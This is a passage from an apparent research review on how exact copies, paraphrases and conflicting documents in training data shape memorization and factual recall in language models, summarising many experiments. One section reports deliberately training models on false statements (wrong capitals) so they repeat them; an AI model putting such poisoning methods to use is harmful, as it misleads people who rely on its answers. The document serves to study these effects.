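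These results don't necessarily contradict the gradient experiments, in which Kazdan and colleagues found that a text and its translation push a capable model in similar directions. Kazdan and colleagues compared the direction of the whole update, while Shilov and colleagues measured how much training raised the probability of one particular string.

Knowing what a text means leaves most of its wording open. If x is a text and z its meaning, the loss on the whole text splits into two parts:

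−ln P(x) = −ln P(z) − ln P(x | z).

Suppose a passage has 30 places where the writer could have chosen between two equally good words. That allows 2³⁰ wordings, or about a billion. A model that predicted the meaning perfectly but gave the two words equal probability in each place would still have a loss of 30 × ln 2, or about 20.8 nats, on the passage. Training on varied paraphrases can reduce the loss that comes from failing to predict the meaning, but only text that shares the original's word choices can train the model to give those words higher probability.

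This can't fully settle the question, because the two measures are related. If a paraphrase's gradient had nearly the same length and direction as the original's, the paraphrase would count almost as much as a copy. But a cosine similarity of only 0.2 or 0.3 between the gradients could easily put an altered text closer to the original than unrelated texts are, and would also fit the low values Shilov and colleagues found for paraphrases. Gradients can therefore carry a clear signal of shared meaning even though most of each update is specific to the wording.

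Model size may also matter, and the largest model in the memorization study had only 2.7 billion parameters. Memorization may depend on wording at every scale, because meaning never determines the exact words. Or larger models trained from scratch may get more from shared meaning, in which case a paraphrase would add a larger fraction of the memorization that an exact copy does. Shilov and colleagues compared three sizes of GPT-Neo and found that altered copies counted slightly more in the smallest. But those copies had some tokens replaced and kept much of the original wording, so the comparison doesn't show whether paraphrases would count more in larger models.

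A better experiment would pretrain models of several sizes from scratch and give each passage one of three treatments: exact copies, paraphrases that share almost no word sequences with it, or texts that share as much wording as the paraphrases but mean something else. The paraphrase group would contain no exact copy. Two comparisons would then matter:

- **The original against unrelated new passages.** If paraphrases gain value with model size, and the texts with a different meaning don't, larger models are getting more from shared meaning.
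- **The original against a new paraphrase of it.** If the model gives both about the same probability, it has learned the content but hasn't memorized that particular text.

Measuring gradient cosines during the same runs would show whether they predict the exact-copy equivalents. Under the first possibility, low-overlap paraphrases would be worth little at every size, while under the second their value would rise with size. The second comparison would show how much of that rise is due to memorization.

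### What each level of deduplication buys

The measured values allow a rough estimate for a corpus that contains ten exact copies of a press release, ten near-copies with 10% of their tokens replaced, and ten paraphrases. The estimate uses an e of 0.65 for each near-copy and 0.13 to 0.34 for each paraphrase, and again assumes that the effects add up.

| Deduplication | Texts left | Worth this many exact copies |
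|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 17.8–19.9 |
| Exact copies | 21 | 8.8–10.9 |
| Exact and near-copies | 11 | 2.3–4.4 |
| Exact copies, near-copies and paraphrases | 1 | 1 |

Exact deduplication roughly halves the total, and removing near-copies eliminates most of the rest. The last step still lowers the probability of the press release, but probably does little to reduce recitation. In tests by Wei and colleagues, models reproduced inserted Wikipedia passages word for word only at sixteen copies, far more than two to four. The paraphrases that do contribute to memorization tend to keep much of the original wording, so a stricter wording-based filter could catch some of them without comparing meanings. Shilov and colleagues suggest that such filters might also improve training efficiency more than semantic deduplication does, though they haven't tested this.

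There are two likely exceptions. Thousands of paraphrases of a text could have a large combined effect, even if each has only 0.13 times the effect of an exact copy. Some short strings also stay the same however the text around them is reworded. Ten articles may describe the same person in entirely different sentences and still print the same phone number. A filter for repeated 50-token passages would miss the repeated number, while a paraphrase filter might reduce the ten articles to one. Nobody has measured how much paraphrase filtering would protect such details, and a single remaining copy could still expose them.

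## Are facts learned better from paraphrases or from repeats?

Paraphrases do little to help a model recite a passage, but they may help it answer questions about the facts in it. A model trained repeatedly on one sentence can lower its loss by memorizing the string and predicting each word from the exact words before it. This works badly when the same fact appears in many wordings, because the words before the answer keep changing. The link between the subject and the fact stays the same, so the model is more likely to learn it. If so, a filter that removes paraphrases could make models worse at recalling facts, even though a filter that removes exact copies does little harm.

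Experiments mostly support the idea that models learn facts better from paraphrases than from repeats when the question uses new wording. The size of the effect varies a great deal, and in some conditions repeats work just as well.

### One biography or five

Allen-Zhu and Li found the largest effect, using biographies of invented people. Each biography had six sentences, on birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work, with about 50 templates for each sentence. The scores below show how well a model with 124 million parameters answered questions about people who did not appear in its training questions.

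| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in the same order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| Five in the same wording, each in a different order | 70% |
| Five in different wordings, all in the same order | 41% |
| Five in different wordings and different orders | 96.6% |

Changing the order of the sentences helped more than changing their wording. A paraphrase that keeps its source's sentence order may therefore be much less useful than one that changes it. Order also explains most of the 9.7%. The model got a third of the birth dates right, which always came straight after the name, but few of the other facts.

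To see what the models had learned, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict each fact from a model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time before the words that introduced it, and nearly 100% of the time at those words. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, accuracy was nearly 100% before the text had given any facts. The first model had in effect learned that someone born on 2 October 1996 who studied communications at MIT works at Meta. It hadn't learned to get from the person's name to the employer, which it needed to do to answer the question.

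### Ten insertions during pretraining

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) found no such advantage. They resumed pretraining a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and added passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Each passage appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, either in the same words or in a new paraphrase each time. They then continued training on ordinary text and tracked the probability the model gave to key phrases in the original sentences, in paraphrases of them, and in sentences that combined several facts from a passage.

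Repeats produced the larger immediate gain on all three, but that gain faded faster, and after 2,000 steps the two groups were at about the same level. Chang and colleagues suggest that slower forgetting is one reason deduplication improves models. However, the difference in forgetting was small and inconsistent. On paraphrased sentences, the fitted rate of forgetting was 0.25 for repeats and 0.23 for paraphrases in a model that had already trained on 500 billion tokens. At 1.5 trillion tokens, it was 0.21 for both.

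### Exposures, batch size and training time

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, tried to explain why these two studies disagree. They continued the pretraining of OLMo 2 models on recent documents, either repeating each document or cycling through the original and nine paraphrases. They also tested how the results depend on batch size, the number of text sequences used for each update. They filled the rest of each batch with general web text, so a larger batch diluted the new documents more.

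With a batch size of 64, a 7-billion-parameter model got better at drawing inferences from repeated documents until about 20 exposures, then got sharply worse as it overfitted to the exact text. With paraphrases, it kept improving until about 40 exposures. The benefit of paraphrasing appeared only in models with at least 7 billion parameters, and paraphrases slightly harmed the 1-billion-parameter model.

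Larger batches removed most of the difference. At a batch size of 256, repeats were nearly as good as paraphrases for inference, and better for recalling facts in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. Lee and colleagues point out that Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 sequences of 512 tokens, while Chang and colleagues used 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens. That is about 49,000 tokens per update compared with 4.2 million.

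Batch size is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. Larger batches help in Lee's experiments because they contain more general text, and Allen-Zhu and Li's pretraining data contained only biographies. The number of exposures also differed. Chang and colleagues stopped at ten, before the point where repeats did harm in Lee's small-batch runs, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li made hundreds of passes over their data. Seven billion parameters can't be a general minimum either, since Allen-Zhu and Li found a huge benefit in a model a fiftieth of that size. Their facts were much simpler than the contents of a research paper or a court opinion.

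Training time matters too. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained tiny models on abstract sequences in which a "fact" is a pair of tokens that always go together. They inserted 100 pairs into sequences from ten templates and varied how many templates each pair appeared in, while keeping the total number of appearances about the same. They then tested whether the model could complete a pair in a template where it had never seen that pair.

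When the templates put the pairs in different positions, the models mostly failed this test on pairs they had seen in only one or two templates, however long training lasted. But variety also slowed learning. After about 3,000 steps, the models did best on pairs with an intermediate number of templates, and by 16,000 steps they did just as well on the pairs with the most varied contexts. When every template put the pair in the same position, low variety caused only a slight delay. A short experiment could therefore favour repeats even if paraphrases would work better with longer training. The models had only four layers and a vocabulary unlike any real language, so the step counts mean little for a large model.

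### Explanations helped more than paraphrases

The main experiment by Lee and colleagues tested a broader kind of variety. After a research paper comes out, people discuss it in blog posts, forum answers and eventually textbooks. Lee and colleagues call such texts "auxiliary views", and had a language model write them for 36 documents: computer science papers, US appeals court opinions and medical case reports. They kept the number of training tokens about these documents the same in every condition, so adding auxiliary views meant fewer repetitions of the original.

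The table shows multiple-choice accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter model in a run that closely followed the model's original pretraining and used a batch size of 1,024.

| Training text | Stated facts | Inferences |
|---|---|---|
| None of the new documents | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Original, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3% | 49.2% |
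| Auxiliary views only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Paraphrases made almost no difference here. Auxiliary views helped with inferences and also with facts stated in the original, even though they contained the tested phrases less often than the original or its paraphrases did. The one advantage of repeating the original over using auxiliary views alone was that the model gave higher probability to the original's own phrases. In a separate comparison across model sizes, auxiliary views did little for the 1-billion-parameter model and helped larger models more.

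The gains are modest and come from a run of only 100 steps, but they matter for how strict a paraphrase filter should be. A blog post explaining why inspectors closed the Harrow Bridge repeats the claim in the original report, but it also adds context and reorders the facts. A filter that deletes close paraphrases but keeps such explanations would remove the less useful kind of repetition, while claim-level deduplication could remove both kinds.

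### Reciting a fact and using it

A model that believes a claim, in the working sense, should also use it in tasks that depend on it. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* by fine-tuning Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10°C. They taught each fact either by repeating one statement in two formats or by giving 24 varied examples, including restatements, questions and answers, and consequences of the fact.

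The models then answered new questions, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. A strict grader accepted only the right conclusion (it would melt), while a lenient one also accepted an answer that only stated the fact. After training on repeats, lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones, so the models could often state a fact that they failed to apply. With varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points. Extra training on the repeated statement didn't consistently improve the models' ability to apply the fact. Varied examples limited to recall questions and restatements still cut the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points, so the benefit didn't depend on including worked applications in the training data.

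O'Neill and colleagues also taught the smaller model twenty facts in a row. By the end, it answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen correctly after training on repeats, and 46% after training on varied examples. A follow-up experiment suggests an explanation for this gap other than varied wording making a fact more durable. They taught one fact, then ten others, and varied the training method for each part.

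| How they taught the original fact | Ten later facts taught with repeats | Ten later facts taught with varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Whether the model had learned the original fact from paraphrases or from repeats made no clear difference to whether it later forgot that fact. Training on repeats of the later facts caused the forgetting. Some trace of the forgotten facts usually remained. When the repeat-trained model failed every question about a fact, the statement of that fact still kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it had gained in training. Most of the wrong answers about these facts contained material from a later fact.

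These experiments used a batch size of 1 and no general text, which is close to the worst case for repeats. Repeated statements also changed the model's parameters more than varied examples did, and that alone could have increased forgetting. In pretraining, where millions of unrelated tokens surround each copy, repeats of one fact should interfere much less with other facts.

### Other facts can supply the variety

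A model may not need varied wording for every fact. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave several biographies to only some of the invented people, the model also answered more questions correctly about the people who had just one. They got a similar benefit by mixing questions about half of the people into pretraining. The model then correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, who had one biography each.

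In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) isolate this effect by fine-tuning a model with 410 million parameters on the capitals of invented countries, in two stages. In the first stage, one copy of the model received each fact in five forms, including questions, commands and dialogue, while another received only statements. In the second stage, both copies trained on the same new capitals, written only as statements ("The capital of X is Y"). Both then completed such statements almost perfectly. But when given the start of a list entry, "- Capital of X:", the statement-only copy never produced the capital, while the copy trained on five forms produced it 97.7% of the time.

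The first stage helped even when it taught different or wrong facts. Training on currencies in other forms raised accuracy on the list entries to 90%, and training on wrong capitals raised it to 64%. But paraphrased statements barely helped. In a test with 5% extra material, accuracy was 38.1% when that material used other request forms and 0.3% when it consisted of paraphrased statements. The model also still did poorly on some forms that shared no pair of adjacent tokens with its earlier training.

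The increase from 9.7% to 96.6% is therefore a poor guide to how much paraphrase filtering would harm a large model. Web text contains huge numbers of questions, lists and dialogues about other subjects. If a filter removed the paraphrases of one bridge report, the model could still learn how to answer a question about a closure date from text about other bridges. It would lose more if the filter treated most questions and answers in the corpus as duplicates of encyclopedia text and removed them.

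### The Hubble models

Most of these experiments used small models or brief additional training. Wei and colleagues made a rare comparison using models they pretrained from scratch. The main Hubble collection has eight models, one for each combination of model size (1 or 8 billion parameters), training length (100 or 500 billion tokens), and whether the text contained inserted passages. These passages included book extracts, court cases, biographies and test questions, and each appeared up to 256 times. They made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus, too little to harm the models' general abilities.

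For the same number of insertions, models trained on the larger corpus usually memorized less, because each insertion was a smaller share of their training. The 8-billion-parameter models memorized after fewer insertions than the smaller ones. When passages were inserted only during the first quarter of training, additional 1-billion-parameter models showed no measurable memorization of them at the end. These models memorized more when the passages were inserted only in the last quarter than when they were spread across the whole run.

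Wei and colleagues trained two further models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, in which paraphrases took the place of exact copies for two kinds of insertion. A biography that would otherwise have appeared 64 times appeared in 64 wordings instead. A program checked that each one kept every personal detail. The larger model's results depended on how much of the biography the prompt supplied:

- When the prompt gave every detail except one, the exact-copy model picked the missing detail from a list of candidates 100% of the time. The paraphrase model managed 89%.
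- When the prompt gave only the person's name, the paraphrase model was more accurate at high numbers of insertions.

A prompt containing a nearly complete biography resembles the training text, which favours a model that has memorised the string, while a prompt with only a name is closer to an ordinary question. The result also suggests that batch size doesn't fully explain the earlier disagreement, because Hubble used large batches of 1,024 sequences. Paraphrases may have had an advantage here because the highest insertion counts were far above the ten exposures that Chang and colleagues used. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases couldn't generate personal details from a name alone, so model size still mattered.

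The other paraphrased insertions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Both paraphrase models scored no better than chance on the original questions. This may have little to do with learning facts, because an ordinary Hubble model with 8 billion parameters and the same amount of training scored only 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. The correct answer was also just a letter, and a model probably has more trouble connecting a letter with a reworded question than a university with a person's name.

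### Frequency and rare facts

Deduplication by meaning also reduces how often a fact appears, and frequency is strongly related to recall. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. They measured each fact's frequency by counting the training documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer, such as France and Paris. The correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of a correct answer was 0.93.

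For English, a cutoff of 108 documents best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't, classifying 82% of facts correctly. The model still recalled some facts that were rare in another language, mainly because they were common in English. This transfer was limited and mostly involved names.

The correlation doesn't show how much each kind of repetition contributes, because a count of documents combines copies, paraphrases and independent reports. Common facts also tend to appear in more varied contexts, so Liu and colleagues would have found a similar pattern even if only the number of distinct wordings mattered.

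Chang and colleagues propose a mechanism in which how often a fact appears in training matters in itself. Each encounter slightly raises the probability the model assigns to the fact, and the gain then decays. If the next encounter comes soon enough, the gains accumulate. If the gap is longer than some threshold, the gain from one encounter is lost before the next, and more training at the same frequency won't help.

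On this account, filtering affects rare facts in two opposite ways. A fact in n documents of a corpus with T tokens comes up about once every T/n tokens. If a filter keeps a share f of the corpus and a share r of the documents that state the fact, the average gap becomes

(f/r) · (T/n).

The gap grows if the filter removes a larger share of the documents that state the fact than of the whole corpus. For example, if a filter halves a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the gap grows when it removes more than half of those documents.

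| Fact | Documents before | Documents after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in one unique document | 1 | 1 | 10 trillion tokens | 5 trillion tokens |
| Stated in 100 rewordings of one press release | 100 | 1 | 100 billion | 5 trillion |
| Stated in 100 independent reports, mostly removed by a loose filter | 100 | 20 | 100 billion | 250 billion |
| Widely known | 100,000 | 20,000 | 100 million | 250 million |

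Deduplication makes a fact with only one document relatively more common, though it may still be too rare to learn. A widely known fact remains frequent enough to learn. The main losses would be among facts stated in a few dozen or a few hundred texts, nearly all of them rewordings of one source. These probably include many details about small companies, local events and minor products. The surviving document for each fact would also give the model only one wording and one order of information.

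These predictions come from a simple model of forgetting. To test them directly, researchers could insert invented facts into a corpus at several frequencies, as exact copies, paraphrases or independent reports, and train models with and without a paraphrase filter. Replacing the text the filter deletes with unrelated new text would keep the amount of training constant and separate the effect of losing paraphrases from the effect of a smaller corpus.

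### Removing repeats and then writing new ones

Some developers remove repeated text from their training data and then add repetition back by generating paraphrases. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend having a small language model rewrite pretraining text, especially for rare but important facts. *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini et al., 2024) introduced WRAP, a method that uses a model to paraphrase web documents and trains on both the paraphrases and the originals. A paraphrase filter run after such a step would delete much of the new text.

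In *Knowledge-Instruct* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2025), a language model extracts the facts from each document, removes any that duplicate another in meaning, and writes several paraphrases of each remaining fact. A program then turns the paraphrases into instructions and responses for fine-tuning. The researchers tested the method with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on invented companies and on obscure facts from Wikipedia (a subset of the PopQA dataset).

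| Training text | Invented companies | Obscure facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| Original documents | 4.2% | 40.5% |
| Each document rephrased 100 times | 17.7% | 49.2% |
| Paraphrases of separate facts, as instructions | 81.8% | 76.8% |

Rephrasing whole documents helped, but much less than separating out the facts. The last two rows differ in several ways, though, including the format of the training text, which was closer to the test questions in the last row.

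Rewriting can look worthless if developers judge it only by how well the model predicts web pages. By that measure, Qin and colleagues found that machine rewrites lost value as models grew. Lee and colleagues tested models on the documents' content and found that auxiliary views helped larger models more. The models and rewriting methods differed, so the results don't contradict each other. A developer who wants a model to recall rare facts better would need to test that recall directly.

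Removing paraphrases and then generating new ones can make sense because it lets developers choose which facts appear in varied wordings. On the web, a celebrity's birthday appears in thousands of wordings and a small town's bridge closure in one or two. A pipeline could reduce each fact to a single text and then generate ten versions of it. Ovadia and colleagues instead want the training set to reflect how often facts appear in the original documents. They remove equivalent facts only within a document, so a fact that ten documents state still gets ten sets of paraphrases. Equalizing the counts across documents would help a model learn rare facts, but it would also give an error on one obscure page as many wordings as a well-supported fact.

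## When documents disagree, does the claim repeated most often win?

When training documents disagree, a model divides probability between the competing answers, and it may favor the one that appears in more documents. There is a simple reason to expect this, and experiments support it fairly well when the answers differ only in frequency. Writing style, source and training order also matter, and it is unclear how many extra documents it takes to offset them.

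### Why training matches frequencies

Six of the seven bridge texts date the closure to 2014 and one dates it to 2016. Suppose that all seven had the same words before the year. If the model gives 2014 a probability of p and 2016 the rest, its total loss on the year is

−6 ln p − ln(1 − p).

With six documents for one answer and one for the other, the total loss is smallest when the model gives the first answer a probability of p = 6/7, or about 0.86. In general, with n_A documents for one answer and n_B for the other, the best value is n_A/(n_A + n_B). Greater confidence increases the total loss, from 2.9 at p = 6/7 to 4.7 at p = 0.99. Training therefore pushes the model toward reproducing each answer's share of the documents, whichever answer is true.

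How often the majority claim wins depends on how people use the model. If a program samples from the model's probabilities, it will answer 2016 about one time in seven. If it always takes the most probable answer, it will answer 2014 every time, even if 2014 led by only one document.

The argument makes three assumptions:

- The text before the answer is interchangeable, so the model has no clue about which documents to follow except their number.
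- The model has the capacity to store both answers.
- Later training leaves the resulting preference alone.

### Right and wrong solutions in equal numbers

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tests a case where correct and wrong answers are equally common. The main experiment trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the errors were random, such as turning 2x + 15 into 2x + 11. In another, the wrong solutions to all problems of a given type followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

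Researchers usually score such experiments by comparing the correct answer with a single wrong one, which overstates the preference for the truth. Suppose half the training solutions are correct and the other half contain an error that takes one of 12 equally common forms, with no way for the model to predict which. A model that only matches frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.5/12, or about 0.04. It favors the correct solution over any particular wrong one by 12 to 1, even though it gives correct and wrong solutions the same total probability.

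Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions the error generator could have produced. On this measure, a model that matches frequencies scores exactly 50%. The table shows how the result depends on the scoring method. Pair accuracy is the share of problems where the model favours the correct solution over the one wrong solution in its training data. The other columns show the correct solution's share of the probability.

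| Parameters | Random errors: pair accuracy | Random errors: share against the one error seen | Random errors: share against all possible errors | One false rule: share, answers of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 65.5% | 18.6% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 76.0% | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 80.3% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 77.6% | 59.0% | 49.3% |

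When the errors were random, the largest of these models gave correct solutions 59% of the probability, a modest but real preference. Small models spread probability over strings they have never seen, so the smaller models' low scores don't mean that they preferred errors. Even on a related set of problems with no errors, the smallest model gave wrong answers 36% of the probability.

No model preferred the truth when the false answers followed one consistent rule. Larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, also favoured correct solutions more often over random errors (54 to 57% of the time) than over errors that followed a consistent rule (49 to 51%). Another version of the test used Wikipedia paragraphs with names swapped throughout, so that every "France" became "Japan". The models favoured the original paragraph over the swapped one 46 to 49% of the time.

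The one exception was a false rule that added a fixed amount to the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct. With this rule, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 56% of the time. Krestnikov has no explanation for this, so it isn't clear which false rules a model will treat as equal to the truth.

### When wrong answers outnumber right ones

Another test changed the frequencies directly by giving each problem one correct solution and one, two or four solutions with random errors. The model had 86 million parameters and was trained twice for each row.

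| Wrong solutions per correct one | Correct share if the model matches frequencies | Measured share | Measured share, answers of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 31.4% |

Correct solutions' share of the probability fell as errors multiplied, as the frequency argument predicts, but it stayed above the predicted value. With four wrong solutions for every correct one, correct solutions got about a third of the probability instead of a fifth. However, the errors were random and mostly differed from one another, so the correct solution was still about as common as any single wrong one.

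A consistent false rule is harder to overcome because all the wrong documents agree. Krestnikov tested this only in the smallest model, using pair accuracy, which is a fair measure when there is only one wrong answer. The model favoured the false answer in 72% of problems when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, in 85% when 70% did, and in 90% when 80% did. A model that matched the frequencies perfectly would favour the majority answer every time, so the remaining cases probably reflect this model's limited ability.

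A coordinated false claim resembles the consistent rule more than the random errors. Suppose 100 pages give a year for the bridge closure, and only 20 give the correct year, 2014. If the other 80 are honest mistakes spread evenly over ten other years, each wrong year has 8 pages and 2014 is still the most probable answer. But if 21 pages all gave 2016, that year would become more probable than 2014. Real mistakes fall between these two cases, since people copy one another's errors.

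The comparison has limits. A false rule covers thousands of problems, and a model can learn to apply it to new ones, but it has to memorize a single false date. A campaign that tells a story whose details follow from one another may be closer to a rule. The preference for correct solutions also may not carry over to dates and names, because a model can learn the rules of arithmetic and use them to predict a correct sum, but it can't work out from a rule when a bridge closed.

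Krestnikov also found that predictable errors do better than unpredictable ones. In one test, a digit in the problem determined which of several errors appeared. Models that could learn this pattern gave correct solutions only a 43 to 45% share against the whole set of possible errors. The correct solution still beat the error that the digit selected, and the low share may mean the models were less sure of their arithmetic.

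### Style and source

Real documents also differ in ways that could help a model predict which claim each one makes. If newspapers give 2014 and forum posts give 2016, a model can lower its loss by predicting 2014 in newspaper prose and 2016 in a forum post. The model's answer to a question would then depend partly on which kind of text the question resembles.

*Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reports a preference that didn't depend on that resemblance. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had five biographies in one style and five in another, and the two sets gave different facts. The researchers then checked which version of each fact the model gave a higher probability in a short, plain statement.

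| Comparison | How often the model favoured the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper or novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report or novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper or social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific report or social media | 59.1% |
| Good or poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper or scientific report | 50.3% |

Models still favoured claims from newspapers over claims from novels 64.8% of the time when the test statements were written like a novel. In the original test of these two styles, the preference for newspapers was 80% for claims about birth dates but 55% for claims about employers. Larger Pythia models favoured newspapers over social media more strongly than smaller ones did.

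Li and colleagues suggest that models learn which features mark text that agrees with the rest of the data. To test this, they put invented newspaper names at the start of biographies and divided the newspapers into two groups. For some people, additional biographies supported the first group's facts over the second group's by a ratio of up to nine to one. For other people, each group supplied one biography, and the two disagreed. The model came to favour the first group's facts about these people too. When the additional biographies supported both groups equally, it had no preference. The same method reversed the model's preference for newspapers over novels.

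Frequency can therefore matter indirectly, because a source gains credibility when other text repeats its claims, and this helps it in disputes where both claims appear equally often. The supporting biographies stated the same facts in different templates, so paraphrases were enough to make a source look reliable. If pretraining works the same way, a model could be more likely to believe an outlet's exclusive claims when other sites often reword its other stories.

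*Taken out of context* (2023) reports a similar result. Its fine-tuning data included conflicting descriptions of fictional chatbots from two news sources, along with unattributed examples that matched one source more often than the other. The models learned to give the more reliable source's answer.

In both experiments, the source's name came first. When Li and colleagues moved it to the end, the model's internal activity no longer separated the two groups of newspapers, presumably because the model predicts the facts before it reaches the name. Ordinary pretraining text often doesn't name its source at all. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) proposes putting each page's web address before its text. The address helps mainly by grouping documents from the same source, and scrambled addresses also do this. Training this way could also lead models to treat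 documents from different sources differently.

A model may also favor a claim because it sounds plausible, even if it is false. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports a test in which the prompt gave examples of obviously true claims and obviously false ones, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan". The model then had to judge surprising truths and common misconceptions. Its ability to tell them apart rose and fell during pretraining instead of improving steadily.

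Even when documents state the same fact, a model may recognise it only in some contexts. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) counted names in the training data of the OLMo 2 models and tested the models on relations that hold both ways. One model accepted that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona but rejected that Raul has a sibling named Diego. The models generally recognised a fact more readily when the much more common name came first. A model might therefore give a false date when asked about the bridge, but not name the bridge when asked what happened on that date.

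So context matters, but the experiments don't show how much it weakens the effect of frequency. Li and colleagues measured preferences only on facts where each competing version had the same number of biographies. They didn't test how many novel-style documents it would take to outweigh one newspaper article.

### Room for both answers

A model with too little capacity may store only the common answer, instead of storing both the common and rare answers in proportion to how often they appear. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that recall quality rises along an S-shaped curve with model size and with how often a topic occurs in training. By that pattern, recalling a rarely stated claim takes a larger model than recalling a common one.

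The best evidence from real disagreements comes from Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*. They searched low-ranked web pages for conflicting accounts of the same fact, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. They kept a case only if authoritative sources elsewhere supported both accounts. They asked 32 models the resulting 1,094 questions without giving them any documents.

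The best model, Kimi K3, gave both accounts for 52% of the questions and only one for another 45%. In the Qwen3.5 family, the share of questions for which the model gave both accounts rose from 1.7% at 2 billion parameters to 32% at 397 billion.

Pan and colleagues also counted the web documents behind each account. The larger the gap between the two counts, the more often models gave only one account. A regression separated the two sides:

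- One standard deviation more documents for the less common account went with a 15-point rise in answers that gave both.
- The same increase for the more common account went with a 10-point drop in failed answers and a 14-point rise in answers that gave only one.

An account that few documents state seems to lose even when authoritative sources support it. However, these findings are associations, and the counts come from a public corpus rather than the models' own training data.

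A model may still contain an account that its answer leaves out. Letting GPT-5.6 Sol reason before it answered raised its share of complete answers by 14 percentage points. Reasoning slightly lowered that share in the smallest Qwen models. In some cases where reasoning hurt, the model treated one account as the consensus and dropped the other.

Experiments with planted errors suggest that models can hold both a misconception and the correct method. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate students with particular mathematical misconceptions. This often made the model worse at solving problems correctly. Mixing in correct examples fixed that, and the model could still reproduce each misconception where it applied.

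A model that has learned conflicting versions of a fact may answer less consistently. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) calls this "intra-memory conflict" and measures it by how much the meaning of a model's answers varies across samples. Such conflict may not make a model easier to persuade. Passages in the prompt were least persuasive about facts that tend to change, which are the most likely to appear in conflicting versions.

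### What later training changes

The claim repeated most often doesn't always win, because a short burst of later training can override a much larger number of earlier documents. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, continued training eight existing models on 1,000 statements per country that named the wrong capital, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". The original training data must have paired France with Paris far more often, yet the models then favoured the wrong capital on 96 to 100% of direct questions.

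The old answer was still in the models, though. The researchers also used the models in a game with eight city cards, including the true capital and the false one. A model answered seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital was among four named cities, and a fixed rule then picked the card that best fitted its answers. The rule picked the false capital only 2 to 14 percentage points more often than it did for models trained on 1,000 true statements.

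One 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave the false capital in answer to 99% of direct questions but acted on it in only 3% of games. A model can therefore repeat a claim when asked directly without believing it in the working sense, which requires using the claim in other tasks. The false training still made the model worse at the games. It picked the right card 88% of the time, compared with 96% after truthful training, because its mixed answers often led to a third city. Later training on the truth restored the direct answers but not the decisions that depended on them.

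The effect of ordinary post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, is less clear. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compares 31 models on questions where the prompt contradicts a memorized fact. Post-training made some model families rely more on memory and others less. A conflict between prompt and memory differs from one between two memorized claims, but this result gives no reason to assume that post-training leaves a model's preference between such claims unchanged.

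### Ten paraphrases against ten copies

No published study seems to have trained a model on ten paraphrases of one claim and ten exact copies of a rival claim. The experiments above don't vary the number of wordings separately from the number of documents. Li and colleagues, for instance, used five templates for each competing version of a person's life.

If only frequency mattered, the copied claim and the paraphrased claim would tie. Research on undisputed facts suggests that the paraphrased claim would do better when the question uses new wording, at least after many exposures. The copied claim should win when the prompt repeats its exact words. With only ten exposures, the difference could easily be small, since Chang and colleagues found no lasting advantage for paraphrases after that many.

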